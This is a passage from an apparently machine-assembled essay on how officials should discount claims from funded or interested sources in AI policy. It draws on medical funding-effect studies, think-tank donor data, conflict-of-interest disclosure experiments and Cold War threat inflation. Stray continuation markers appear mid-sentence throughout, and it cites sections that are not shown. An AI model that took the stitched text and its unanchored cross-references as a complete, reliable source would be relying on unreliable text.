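A witness who knowingly lies to Congress under oath about something material can go to prison for up to five years, and a separate law against false statements can apply to witnesses who are not under oath. But these laws do little about sincere bias or selective reporting. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a businessman whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, but did not mention that he had also had one. The Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction because his answer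 was literally true, and said it was the lawyer's job to ask a follow-up question. A committee can ask one only if its members know enough to notice what the witness left out.

Federal agencies hear from a wider range of people. An agency that wants to make a rule normally publishes a draft, invites written comments from anyone and has to consider them before deciding. Commenters generally don't have to say who funds them.

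In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied comments from 40 dockets on AI. A docket is the file where an agency collects comments on a proposed rule or a request for information. They removed very short submissions, duplicates and mass mailings, then used AI models to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At the same length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Individuals cited even fewer sources than businesses, so having no company to protect did not make people supply more evidence.

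This is some evidence against the idea that companies win by overwhelming regulators with research, at least in public comments. But the researchers counted citations, which are an imperfect measure of evidence. A cloud company may give an agency valuable facts about its customers' use of AI without citing anything, and a university may cite ten irrelevant papers. Companies may also leave the citing to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate.

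About half of the comments from businesses cited the organisation's own work, and the researchers found no reliable difference between businesses and other groups. Just 38 organisations, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, made 55% of all self-citations. An agency that wants independent evidence should therefore check who wrote the cited sources, even when a comment comes from a university.

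### What independence can cost

Since so many experts work for the labs, independent evaluators have to compete with the labs for staff, as METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in government, where policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies for expertise.

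An informed speaker with a stake can be more useful than a neutral one who knows little, so an official who excludes everyone with a stake may lose the better source. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that a Chinese factory will or won't meet its target. A neutral academic with only public data gets such questions right 60% of the time, so the academic's "yes" raises the probability to 60% and a "no" lowers it to 40%. A chipmaker knows the answer from its suppliers, but wants the official to believe the factory will succeed. It says "yes" 95% of the time when the factory will meet its target and 50% of the time when it won't. Its "yes" raises the probability to 66%, and its "no" lowers it to 9%.

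A strict rule would also exclude many people outside industry. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that most of the academic computer scientists it covered had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them. An agency that turned them all away might be left with neutral experts who had never worked on a large model.

These are good reasons to let companies speak, but they don't justify letting companies choose who checks their claims. Gujarat's plants still ran their own machinery and let the auditors in. A lab could likewise explain its model to an evaluator it had not chosen, and the explanation would probably improve the evaluation.

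People with no stake at all are harder to find. Epoch AI publishes data on AI trends that policymakers use, and its *Support us* page lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving. Any organisation that depends so heavily on one donor might hesitate to publish something the donor would dislike. Paying evaluators from public funds would not remove the problem, because governments have money at stake too.

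Groups other than AI companies might also try to influence an official evaluator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, schools, healthcare providers and media companies. Random assignment and back-checks would make it harder for anyone to buy a particular result, but would do less to stop them from influencing which questions the evaluators ask.

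### The facts that divide the four views

The four views disagree partly about how strongly funding influences conclusions. If sponsors rarely change what researchers find or publish, officials can judge the argument and ignore who paid for it, and a new system of evaluators would be an expensive way to fix a small problem. If the effect is large but predictable, officials can adjust for it. Independence is most valuable if the effect is large and varies too much between cases for anyone to estimate.

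People also disagree about whether audiences correct for a speaker's interest. Discounting works only if listeners who learn of a stake reduce their trust by roughly the right amount. If they reduce it too little, they need independent evidence or an opponent to point out what the speaker left out. If they reduce it too much, they may do better to read a study before learning who paid for it.

The remaining disagreement is over how accurate past claims from people with a stake have been. A company deserves some trust if its forecasts have usually been right, even when it profits from them, and less if it has repeatedly erred in its own favour. With a long enough record, an official could estimate b and would then have less need to replace analysts who have a stake with neutral ones.

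## How far funding changes what researchers and think tanks conclude

The *funding effect* is the tendency of sponsored research to favour the sponsor more often than other research does. Researchers have measured it most carefully in medicine, where thousands of studies have tested whether a product works and the sponsor is disclosed in many of them. There are fewer clean comparisons in policy research, so an official has to judge how much of the medical evidence applies to it.

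### Drug and device studies

The best-known estimate comes from a 2017 paper by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* drew on 75 papers, many of which compared studies sponsored by drug and device companies with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). If half of independent studies favour a drug, a ratio of 1.34 means that about 67% of company studies do.

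Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference in how the two groups of studies assigned patients to treatments or followed them up. The company studies were better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment, but their conclusions matched their results less often. An official who checked only the usual signs of a well-run study would probably miss the bias.

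The gap may be larger when researchers interpret other people's studies. Cochrane's *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* looked at reviews that gather and assess the existing research on a treatment. Those with financial ties to companies had favourable conclusions 1.98 times as often as those without them (1.26 to 3.11, from 411 reviews). But the one study that compared how often the reviews' results were favourable, covering 124 reviews, found no clear difference. Authors with ties may have interpreted similar evidence more generously. This is a worry for policy because many think-tank reports also interpret data that someone else collected.

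Medical guidelines are closer still to policy advice, since they are written to guide doctors' decisions. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which the ratio for favourable recommendations was 1.26. The interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so there may be no effect.

A ratio of 1.3 also isn't a pure measure of bias, because companies choose what to test. If they pick the drugs most likely to work, their trials should succeed more often. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) found in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* that 89% of 409 trials with industry funding favoured the sponsor's treatment. But we don't know how often the same treatments would have succeeded with another funder, and trials that fail are probably less likely to become highly cited.

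Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, got around this problem by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. For example, the drug company Wyeth alone funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the other three trials. Across all the antidepressants and antipsychotics in the data, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its maker sponsored the trial.

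Most of this effect came from which trials were published. Companies were more likely to publish a trial if their drug had done well in it, while the link was weaker for unsponsored drugs. Oostrom estimated that if three more trials had been run for every one in the data, the missing trials could account for about 90% of the effect. This estimate is rough because it assumes the missing trials resemble the few unpublished ones Oostrom could find. Differences in dosage, trial length, trial size and patients explained only about 4% of the effect, also with wide uncertainty.

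The effect was smaller for trials that researchers had *preregistered*, meaning publicly recorded before enrolling patients. In *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani (2023) found that drug trials without preregistration showed a suspicious jump in the number of results that only just passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

### What happens when a competitor pays

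Studies of food and drink provide another test, because some companies want a product to look good and others want it to look bad. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight.

| Who funded the review | Reviews | Conclusions favourable to sweeteners |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of artificial sweeteners | 4 | 4 |
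| No disclosed industry funder | 23 | 15 |
| Competitors, from the sugar and water industries | 4 | 0 |

The effect of funding shows up only when sponsors are separated by what they wanted, because their money went with opposite conclusions. Taken together, four of the eight industry-funded reviews (50%) were favourable, compared with 65% of the other reviews, which would suggest that industry money made reviews slightly more critical. Separating the sponsors also counts against the idea that industry researchers are just more optimistic about products, because those paid by the sugar and water industries were not optimistic about sweeteners.

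Eight reviews is a tiny sample, but if the sponsor made no difference, the chance that sweetener makers would have funded all four favourable reviews is 1 in 70.

The pattern was similar for authors' own financial ties. Of 22 reviews whose authors had ties to food companies, 18 were favourable, and competitors had funded all four exceptions. Of the 9 other reviews, only 1 seems to have been favourable. That figure comes from a table in the paper and fits the published ratio of 7.36 between the two groups. The abstract gives 4 of 9, which seems to be a mistake because it would make the ratio about 1.8.

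In the same data, the group without industry funding was a poor baseline, because 14 of its 15 favourable reviews came from authors with ties to food companies. Many of those ties were hard to spot, since authors had failed to disclose them in 13 of the 22 reviews. Mandrioli and colleagues also counted inconclusive reviews as favourable to sweeteners, reasoning that doubt helps the seller. That is reasonable, but it means the favourable count overstates how positive the reviews were.

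Reviews of sugary drinks also show a large gap. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013) had two researchers classify 18 conclusions from 17 reviews without knowing who had paid for the reviews (one review reached different conclusions for adults and children). Five of the six conclusions from authors with ties to food companies said there was not enough evidence that sugary drinks cause weight gain, compared with two of the other twelve. That is a fivefold difference, but with so few reviews the confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 19. The exception among the six came from a review supported by the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, which presumably had little reason to defend sugar.

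The size of a ratio, such as the fivefold figure or Cochrane's 1.3, depends partly on what the researchers count. Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, reported an odds ratio of 7.61 for articles about soft drinks, juice and milk. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which looks at industry ties in research on language AI, repeats this as "7x more likely". But when an outcome is common, an odds ratio overstates how much more likely it is in one group than another. Among experiments on these drinks, none of those funded only by industry had an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 37% of those with no industry funding. The shares without an unfavourable conclusion were therefore 100% and 63%, a ratio of 1.6.

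Studies that find no funding effect need the same care. Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues (2013), in *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, reviewed 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or with ingredients that feed them. They found no significant link between funding and overall conclusions. However, 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials had positive conclusions, compared with 7 of the 11 with non-industry funding. Positive conclusions were therefore 1.26 times as common in the industry-funded trials, almost the same as Cochrane's figure for results. With only 11 trials in one group, the data are consistent with anything from a small effect in the opposite direction to a doubling of the rate of positive conclusions.

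The formula trials also show how a conclusion can be more favorable than the data support. Of 37 industry-funded trials that measured weight gain, only two found a significant effect, but 14 reported a positive conclusion about weight gain. Some of those 14 conclusions may mean only that babies grew normally on the formula, which is fair to report.

### Corporate gifts and comments to regulators

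The closest policy equivalent to these studies uses the comments that American agencies collect on proposed rules. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) linked comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of gifts from large companies' charitable foundations. The data covered 892 companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had commented at least once.

Researchers found that a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money in the previous year. Shared interests alone don't explain this, because the researchers compared each pair of company and nonprofit with itself in other years. The nonprofit's comments also resembled the donor's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did, and were most similar in the year after a gift. The researchers checked that the

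nonprofit and the donor were not using similar words to argue opposite sides.

Grantees' comments may have helped the companies that funded them. When a company's recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was more similar to the company's comment and more likely to cite the company. This could mean that the agency changed its mind, or only that it answered the company more fully.

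Such overlaps are common on rules with large economic effects, where agencies received three comments from nonprofits with a financial tie to a commenting company for every five comments from companies. About half of those ties involved a gift in the same year or the year before. The researchers couldn't trace gifts that companies or their executives made directly, so they may have missed some attempts at influence.

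Bertrand and Bombardini conservatively estimated that about 7% of corporate giving is politically motivated, so most of it probably has nothing to do with policy. But the politically motivated part was equal to about 36% of what organisations spent on federal lobbying, and companies don't have to report it as lobbying.

The method would suit AI policy well. A researcher could compare what a nonprofit told the Commerce Department about chip exports before and after a gift from a chipmaker, or what it said about AI testing before and after a gift from a lab's investor.

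### Defence and AI think tanks

Research on think tanks has mostly tracked their funding without measuring how it affects their conclusions. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* collected donor lists from 50 leading American think tanks and found that large defence companies gave them at least $34.7 million from 2019 to 2023. About 60% went to the Atlantic Council ($10.2 million), the Center for a New American Security ($6.6 million) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies ($4.1 million). Eighteen of the 50 disclosed almost nothing about their donors. The American Enterprise Institute was one of them, though its moderator at a public event thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support.

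An official who reads about a think tank's work in the news will seldom learn who funds it. Freeman (2023) found in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* that news outlets rarely mention defence funding when they quote experts on policies that would benefit the industry. Responsible Statecraft, Quincy's magazine, has criticised Atlantic Council writers for lamenting damage to the American defence industry without mentioning that the industry funds the council.

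The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) goes further and suggests that such money might explain why so many think tanks backed the American attack on Iran in February 2026. It might, but defence companies would also fund scholars who already favoured a strong military. To tell whether the money changed the think tanks' positions, Quincy would have to compare them with similar ones that took no defence money, or with their own work before they took it.

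Quincy itself opposes what it calls an overly militarised foreign policy, which is partly why it chose to track defence companies and governments. Its figures come from the think tanks' own disclosures, so they are more trustworthy than its explanation of the war.

Quincy's database captures little of the money behind AI policy. It counts IBM and Palantir as Pentagon contractors, but it has no category for chipmakers, AI labs or private foundations. Some of this money is disclosed elsewhere. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which has criticised tight controls on chip exports, lists technology companies among its supporters.

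The largest funder on the side that worries more about AI is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It gave $55 million to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019, and more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation in 2023. RAND received about $280 million a year from the US government over the period that Quincy studied, so the 2023 grants were small for RAND as a whole, but a sum that size could pay for most of a single research team. An official who wants to know whose money a report's authors depend on should ask who funds their programme as well as who funds their institution.

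Coefficient Giving's interest is harder to identify than a sweetener maker's. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for much of its work, was an early investor in Anthropic. Chip controls would probably help that investment, while strict safety rules could help or hurt it. The sweetener studies suggest looking for cases where the funder's interest is clear. If grantees are as willing to support a rule that would plainly cost Anthropic money as one that would help it, the investment probably isn't driving their conclusions. For groups funded by chipmakers, the equivalent would be supporting a requirement to track chips after sale.

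Passing that test would not rule out the influence of the funder's beliefs. Coefficient Giving thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and naturally funds people who find that plausible, which makes their side of the debate larger.

Technology companies can also influence the findings of academic research on AI by refusing researchers access to data, as a lab can with its evaluators. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that these companies control the data researchers need and are a major source of funding for studies of their products.

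### Changed minds or chosen allies

Funders can get favorable conclusions by persuading people or by funding those who already agree with them. Some cases look like persuasion. Bertrand and colleagues describe a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to call the evidence "unclear".

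Other evidence suggests that companies select which research to fund. In the study by Lesser and colleagues, every article with only industry funding was about a drink whose reputation mattered to the sponsor's business. The sponsors were therefore at least choosing topics, and they may also have been choosing studies that they expected to turn out well for them.

*Hall of Mirrors* doesn't settle whether gifts change what nonprofits say or go to nonprofits that already agree with the donor. A nonprofit's comments were closer to the donor's just after a gift than at other times, so long-standing agreement can't explain the whole pattern. But a company could give money when a rule comes up on which the nonprofit happens to agree with it. The researchers accept this possibility but ask how likely it is that companies could target their gifts so precisely.

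Funding can also change a think tank's conclusions by changing who works there, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose half of a think tank's ten reports on export controls are critical of them. A chipmaker then pays for a project on what the controls cost, and the think tank hires three people who already consider them a mistake. If eight of its next ten reports are critical, it will look to outsiders as if its researchers were persuaded.

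If the funder only chose researchers who already agreed with it, the main danger is that an official will think their side is bigger than it is, as in the earlier example of the 100 researchers. If the money changed the report, the official also has to worry about the choice of evidence and the wording of the conclusion.

A company that picks allies to fund can also mislead an agency about how much a nonprofit cares about a rule. A nonprofit that spends weeks on a comment seems to think the rule is very important, but it may have commented only because a company covered the cost. In a leaked email about grantees who would defend Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, a Monsanto executive wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background".

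### How large the discount should be

How much an official should discount a study depends on whether the extra favourable studies appear when the product works or when it doesn't. A ratio of 1.3 therefore doesn't mean that the official should divide the study's weight by 1.3.

Suppose an official starts at even odds on whether a policy works. An independent study says that it does 80% of the time if that is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Half of independent studies are then favourable, and a favourable one raises the official's estimate to 80%. If sponsored studies are favourable 1.3 times as often, 65% of them are. The simplest way to get there is for 30% of the studies that would have been unfavourable to come out favourable instead:

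chance of a favourable study if the policy works = 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.86

chance of a favourable study if it doesn't = 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.44

The likelihood ratio is 0.86 divided by 0.44, or about 2, compared with 4 for an independent study. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of funding effect.

| How many times as often sponsored studies are favourable | Likelihood ratio of a favourable study | Official's estimate afterwards |
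|---|---|---|
| 1 (no funding effect) | 4.0 | 80% |
| 1.15 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 1.3 | 2.0 | 66% |
| 1.6 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 50% |

At 1.3 the discount is modest, since the sponsored study still moves the official's estimate about half as far as an independent one would. The discount should be smaller if part of the gap exists because companies test better products. If that explained half the gap, the row for 1.15 would be about right. An unfavourable sponsored study needs no discount in this example. It lowers the estimate to 20%, as an independent one would, because the sponsor's influence makes such studies rarer but not less accurate.

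Policy reports may deserve a larger discount than drug trials. They rarely have a registry, a fixed outcome or a rule for what counts as success, and Oostrom's results suggest that registration reduces the funding effect. They also tend to rely on interpretation, as medical reviews do. If the ratio of 1.98 for those reviews also applied to policy reports, and half of independent reports were favourable, nearly all sponsored reports would be favourable, so a favourable one would be almost no evidence. But this extrapolates from medicine, and even for medical reviews the ratio could be as low as 1.26.

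Unpublished reports could produce a discount that large even if every author were honest. Suppose a chipmaker commissions ten separate reports, each as accurate as the independent study above, and releases one favourable report if it gets any. It will almost certainly get one if its claim is true, but it will also get one 89% of the time if the claim is false. The official's confidence in the claim should then rise only from 50% to 53%. If the chipmaker had commissioned a single report and promised in advance to publish it, the same report would have justified raising that confidence to 80%. A committee that receives a sponsored report should therefore ask how many others the sponsor paid for, and whether the sponsor could have withheld this one.

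## Whether audiences discount interested claims correctly

An official who has decided how much to discount a sponsored study still has to apply the discount. Experimenters have tested whether people can do this by telling some volunteers about a speaker's interest, keeping it from others, and comparing the two groups' judgments. Most of the volunteers were doctors or students, so the results are only a rough guide to how legislators would react.

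### Doctors who learn who paid for a trial

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2012) reported the experiment behind Drazen's editorial. The researchers invented three drugs and wrote 27 trial abstracts, one for every combination of drug, quality of method and funding statement. Some abstracts named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as the funder, some named a drug company with financial ties to the lead author, and some named no funder. Each of 269 American internists read three of the abstracts.

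The internists could tell good methods from bad, but company funding lowered their opinion of a trial regardless of its methods. According to the medical blog Science-Based Medicine, naming a company as the funder, compared with naming no funder, cut the odds that a doctor would consider the trial highly rigorous by 37%, the odds of confidence in the results by 29%, and the odds of being willing to prescribe the drug by 32%.

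Kesselheim's team thought this discounting was partly misplaced. A summary by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2012) quotes their view that credibility should depend mainly on a trial's rigour, and they thought funding mattered less in well-controlled trials. Whether they are right depends on how sponsors influence results. Suppose a favourable result from a rigorous independent trial raises a reader's confidence from 50% to 95%, and one from a weak trial raises it to 60%. If a sponsor can turn 30% of unfavourable results into favourable ones whatever the methods, those figures fall to 74% and 55%, a much larger drop for the rigorous trial. If good methods limit the sponsor to turning 5%, the rigorous trial still justifies 91% confidence. Oostrom's finding that unpublished trials explain most of the funding effect suggests that good methods offer less protection than that.

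The lower marks for rigour are harder to defend. An abstract of a large, blinded trial describes the same methods whoever paid for it, so a doctor who marks down both the methods and the conclusion may be counting the funding twice. NEJM replied in a blog post that an abstract cannot show every decision behind a trial, such as the choice to compare the new drug with a weak rival.

Two later experiments found no clear effect of funding statements. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French general practitioners one abstract each from a set of 75 real company-funded trials. On a scale from 0 to 10, average confidence was 0.2 points higher when the abstract named the funder and 0.4 points lower when it also gave the authors' conflicts of interest. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

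Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists an abstract about an imaginary antipsychotic. Those who saw that a company had funded the study rated its credibility 4.64 out of 10, and the others rated it 4.76. Yet when asked whether a drug company can influence study results, the psychiatrists rated their agreement 8.0 out of 10 on average. They apparently didn't apply this general belief when they rated the abstract.

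The psychiatrists rated favourable results less credible than unfavourable ones (4.29 versus 5.10), regardless of who funded the trial. A more careful reader would have marked down only the favourable company-funded trial, since a company has little reason to invent an unfavourable result.

*Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* (Lacasse and Leo, 2011) is at the other extreme. Lacasse and Leo asked 50 hospital clinicians to rate a study of an imaginary antidepressant for children. Learning of the researcher's conflicts lowered the credibility score by 11 points out of 35. The "31%" sometimes quoted from the study is this drop as a share of the whole scale. The average score fell by 39%, from 24.2 to 14.7.

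### Why the doctors' reactions differed

Lacasse and Leo disclosed much more than a funder's name to the clinicians in their study, who read that the researcher earned about $100,000 a year from the drug's maker and that an unnamed medical writer had written the paper. The disclosure came before the clinical details, whereas journals usually put it at the end. Some of the lost credibility was probably a reaction to the ghostwriting. Lacasse and Leo belong to a group that campaigns against misleading drug promotion, which doesn't change their numbers but may have influenced which conflicts they chose to test.

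The other three experiments disagree less than they seem to. A standard formula converts an odds ratio into standard deviations, and Kesselheim's ratio for confidence in the results was 0.71:

ln(0.71) × √3/π ≈ −0.19

That is a small effect. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues designed their experiment to detect an effect of 0.5, and the Dutch results don't rule out one of 0.19 either. Doctors in all three countries may have discounted company-funded research slightly.

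Readers may also suspect that a company funded a study when the abstract names no funder, in which case naming the company tells them little. The French and Dutch experiments compared abstracts that disclosed company funding only with abstracts that named no funder. Kesselheim's largest effects came from comparing company funding with NIH funding, and Lacasse and Leo's comparison group read about a researcher who took no industry money. The French and Dutch doctors also did not know that their experiments were about funding disclosure. According to NEJM's post, Kesselheim's internists did know, and this may have prompted them to react to the disclosure.

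### Advisers who exaggerate more after disclosing

In these experiments, readers saw the same abstract whatever they learned about its funding, but a lobbyist can change the message. This matters because, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah in *The Limits of Transparency*, disclosure is part of virtually every conflict-of-interest policy.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested how advisers behave. Students guessed the value of six jars of coins that they saw for about ten seconds, and earned more for accurate guesses. Before guessing, they got written advice from other students who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high.

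The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested an average of $20.16 when the guessers didn't know about the conflict and $24.16 when they did. The guessers' average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69 when they knew. However, people tended to underestimate how much the jars held, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and guessers who sensibly discounted it could end up further away.

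Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports a second experiment that avoided this problem. It had 261 participants and used four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for an average of $190,384. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy, disclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
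|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $204,640 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Average estimate | $203,835 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Disclosing the advisers' conflict of interest led estimators to discount more of the exaggeration, but they still earned less. When estimators didn't know about the conflict, advisers inflated their private estimates by about $31,400, and estimators took off about $11,200, or 36% of the exaggeration. When estimators knew, they took off 50%, but advisers exaggerated by $51,600. The rise in the average estimate could be due to chance, but the fall in estimators' earnings probably isn't.

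Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. One is strategic, as with the firm that adds back whatever the official subtracts. The other is *moral licensing*, where advisers feel freer to mislead people who have been warned.

Estimators may discount an interested party's number too little because a number is hard to ignore once they have heard it. The dissertation describes a test in which 112 students saw a suggested figure for the US population that was 50% above or below the actual figure, then 281 million. Some of them read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A legislator who hears that a safety law will cost a million jobs may likewise still be influenced by that number after learning that an AI lab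 paid for the estimate.

### Later experiments and their limits

Other researchers have found that disclosure can help, and *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of their studies. Koch and Schmidt found less biased advice when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found that disclosure reduced bias where professional norms put the client first.

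Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt's advisers, for example, knew that the true value lay in a narrow range, so a listener who later learned the value could often see that the adviser had lied. Cain helped run the original experiments, so he is partly defending his own work. But the objection is fair when applied to AI policy, where a chipmaker and an AI lab can give very different forecasts of Chinese chip output without either saying anything provably false.

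In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Lobbyists compete for attention too, but a legislator can't easily tell which of them gave good advice last time.

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that people who learned of an adviser's interest could trust the advice less yet feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would hurt the adviser. Cain and Banker note that the pressure eases when people can decide in private. Legislators often can't do that, since lobbyists can look up their votes.

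### Listeners who miss what silence means

A listener also has to notice what an interested speaker leaves out. Unravelling works only if listeners assume the worst about whatever a speaker withholds. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested whether they do, with 324 volunteers over 45 rounds. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing, and a receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for high guesses and receivers for accurate ones.

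Senders with a 4 or a 5 reported it more than 90% of the time, but those with a 2 did so only about 45% of the time, and those with a 1 only 11%. In the sessions without feedback, the number averaged about 1.8 when senders said nothing, and receivers guessed about 2.3, which was about 0.5 too high. A sender with a 2 therefore gained a little by hiding it. Always guessing 1 after silence would have been less accurate, about 0.8 too low on average, because the hidden number was often a 2 or a 3.

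Receivers' stated beliefs help explain the mistake. Without feedback, they thought senders reported a 2 about 27% of the time, when the true figure was about 42%. They also underestimated how often senders reported a 3. Receivers therefore overestimated how often senders withheld middling numbers, and so took silence to be less damning than it was.

Some receivers learned the secret number after every round, and by the last 15 rounds their guesses when a sender stayed silent averaged 1.50, close to the true average of 1.46. But raising the stakes tenfold made no clear difference to receivers, nor did showing players how often senders had hidden each number. Even people who had hidden low numbers themselves as senders remained too trusting as receivers. A committee may do worse, because the receivers knew there was a number to ask for, and a committee may not know what is being withheld.

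### Large and small investors

Stock markets offer evidence from people with their own money at risk. Analysts at investment banks often recommend the shares of companies whose business the bank wants. Cain reports that these analysts issued about six "buy" recommendations for every "sell" early in the 1990s and about fifty by the end of the decade. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated it "buy" or "strong buy".

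*Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) compared large and small trades on the New York Stock Exchange after stock analysts' recommendations. Large traders treated each recommendation as less favorable than its wording. They bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". They discounted even more when the analyst's bank had underwritten the company's shares, helping to sell them to the public. Small traders took the advice literally, buying after both "buy" and "strong buy" and doing nothing after "hold".

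Large traders are often funds that deal with the same analysts for years, so they have had more chances to learn how much to discount their advice. Cain thinks managers in government agencies may also discount well, because they see the same advisers repeatedly. But a fund can watch what happens to a share price after each recommendation, while an agency that hears every month that a foreign rival is "seven months behind" may never find out whether this was true.

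### What a committee could do differently

Legislators still need funding statements, because they can't adjust for a stake they don't know about. But the house-price experiment suggests that a warning can leave listeners worse off if they have no other information and the speaker exaggerates more in response. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports one remedy, showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side. A committee could print its own researchers' estimate of Chinese chip output next to Nvidia's and Anthropic's.

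Committee staff could also judge the quality of a report before learning who paid for it. One person would remove the names, and another would grade the methods and write down how persuasive the report would be if it came from someone with no stake. The second person would see the funder's name only after that, and would then apply a discount. This would stop the funder's name from lowering the marks for methods, as it seems to have done with Kesselheim's internists. None of these experiments tested this procedure on legislators, though, and staff could often guess the sponsor, for example when a report defends chip exports with figures from Nvidia's sales records.

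Listeners tend not to be suspicious enough when a speaker leaves out a figure, so a committee should require the figure instead of relying on members to infer it. It could ask every chipmaker how many of its chips it knows have reached forbidden buyers, and every AI lab how many dangerous incidents it has recorded, with "none" and "we don't know" as separate answers.

Feedback is harder to arrange because hardly anyone scores strategic claims. Many are too vague to score, and others take so long to resolve that the committee members who heard them have left. Even if one forecast resolved every month, a committee would need almost four years to get the 45 rounds of feedback that Jin and colleagues' volunteers got in one session. It could start with questions that can be answered within months, such as how the next Chinese open-weight model will score on a public test, and read out each witness's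 last forecast and the result before taking a new one.

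## What happened to Cold War warnings about Soviet weapons

Few people check the accuracy of today's strategic claims, but historians can check some from the Cold War, when the US Air Force, weapons makers and politicians repeatedly warned that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States. The US government has since declassified many of its forecasts, and some Soviet records are now in archives, so historians can compare the forecasts with what Soviet factories built.

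*Threat inflation* means presenting a danger as greater or nearer than the evidence warrants. A warning can turn out to be wrong without being inflated, if the evidence available at the time supported it. In the early 1940s, physicists such as Leo Szilard urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany was building one. Hitler had decided against a crash programme by June 1942, but the physicists had little way of knowing that. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022, says their fears were mistaken but that they were right to press ahead given what they knew.

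Inflated claims tend to err in the speaker's favor and persist despite contrary evidence, whereas honest mistakes should go in both directions and shrink as evidence comes in. These signs can mislead, because honest analysts who share the same bad information will all make the same mistake.

### The bomber gap

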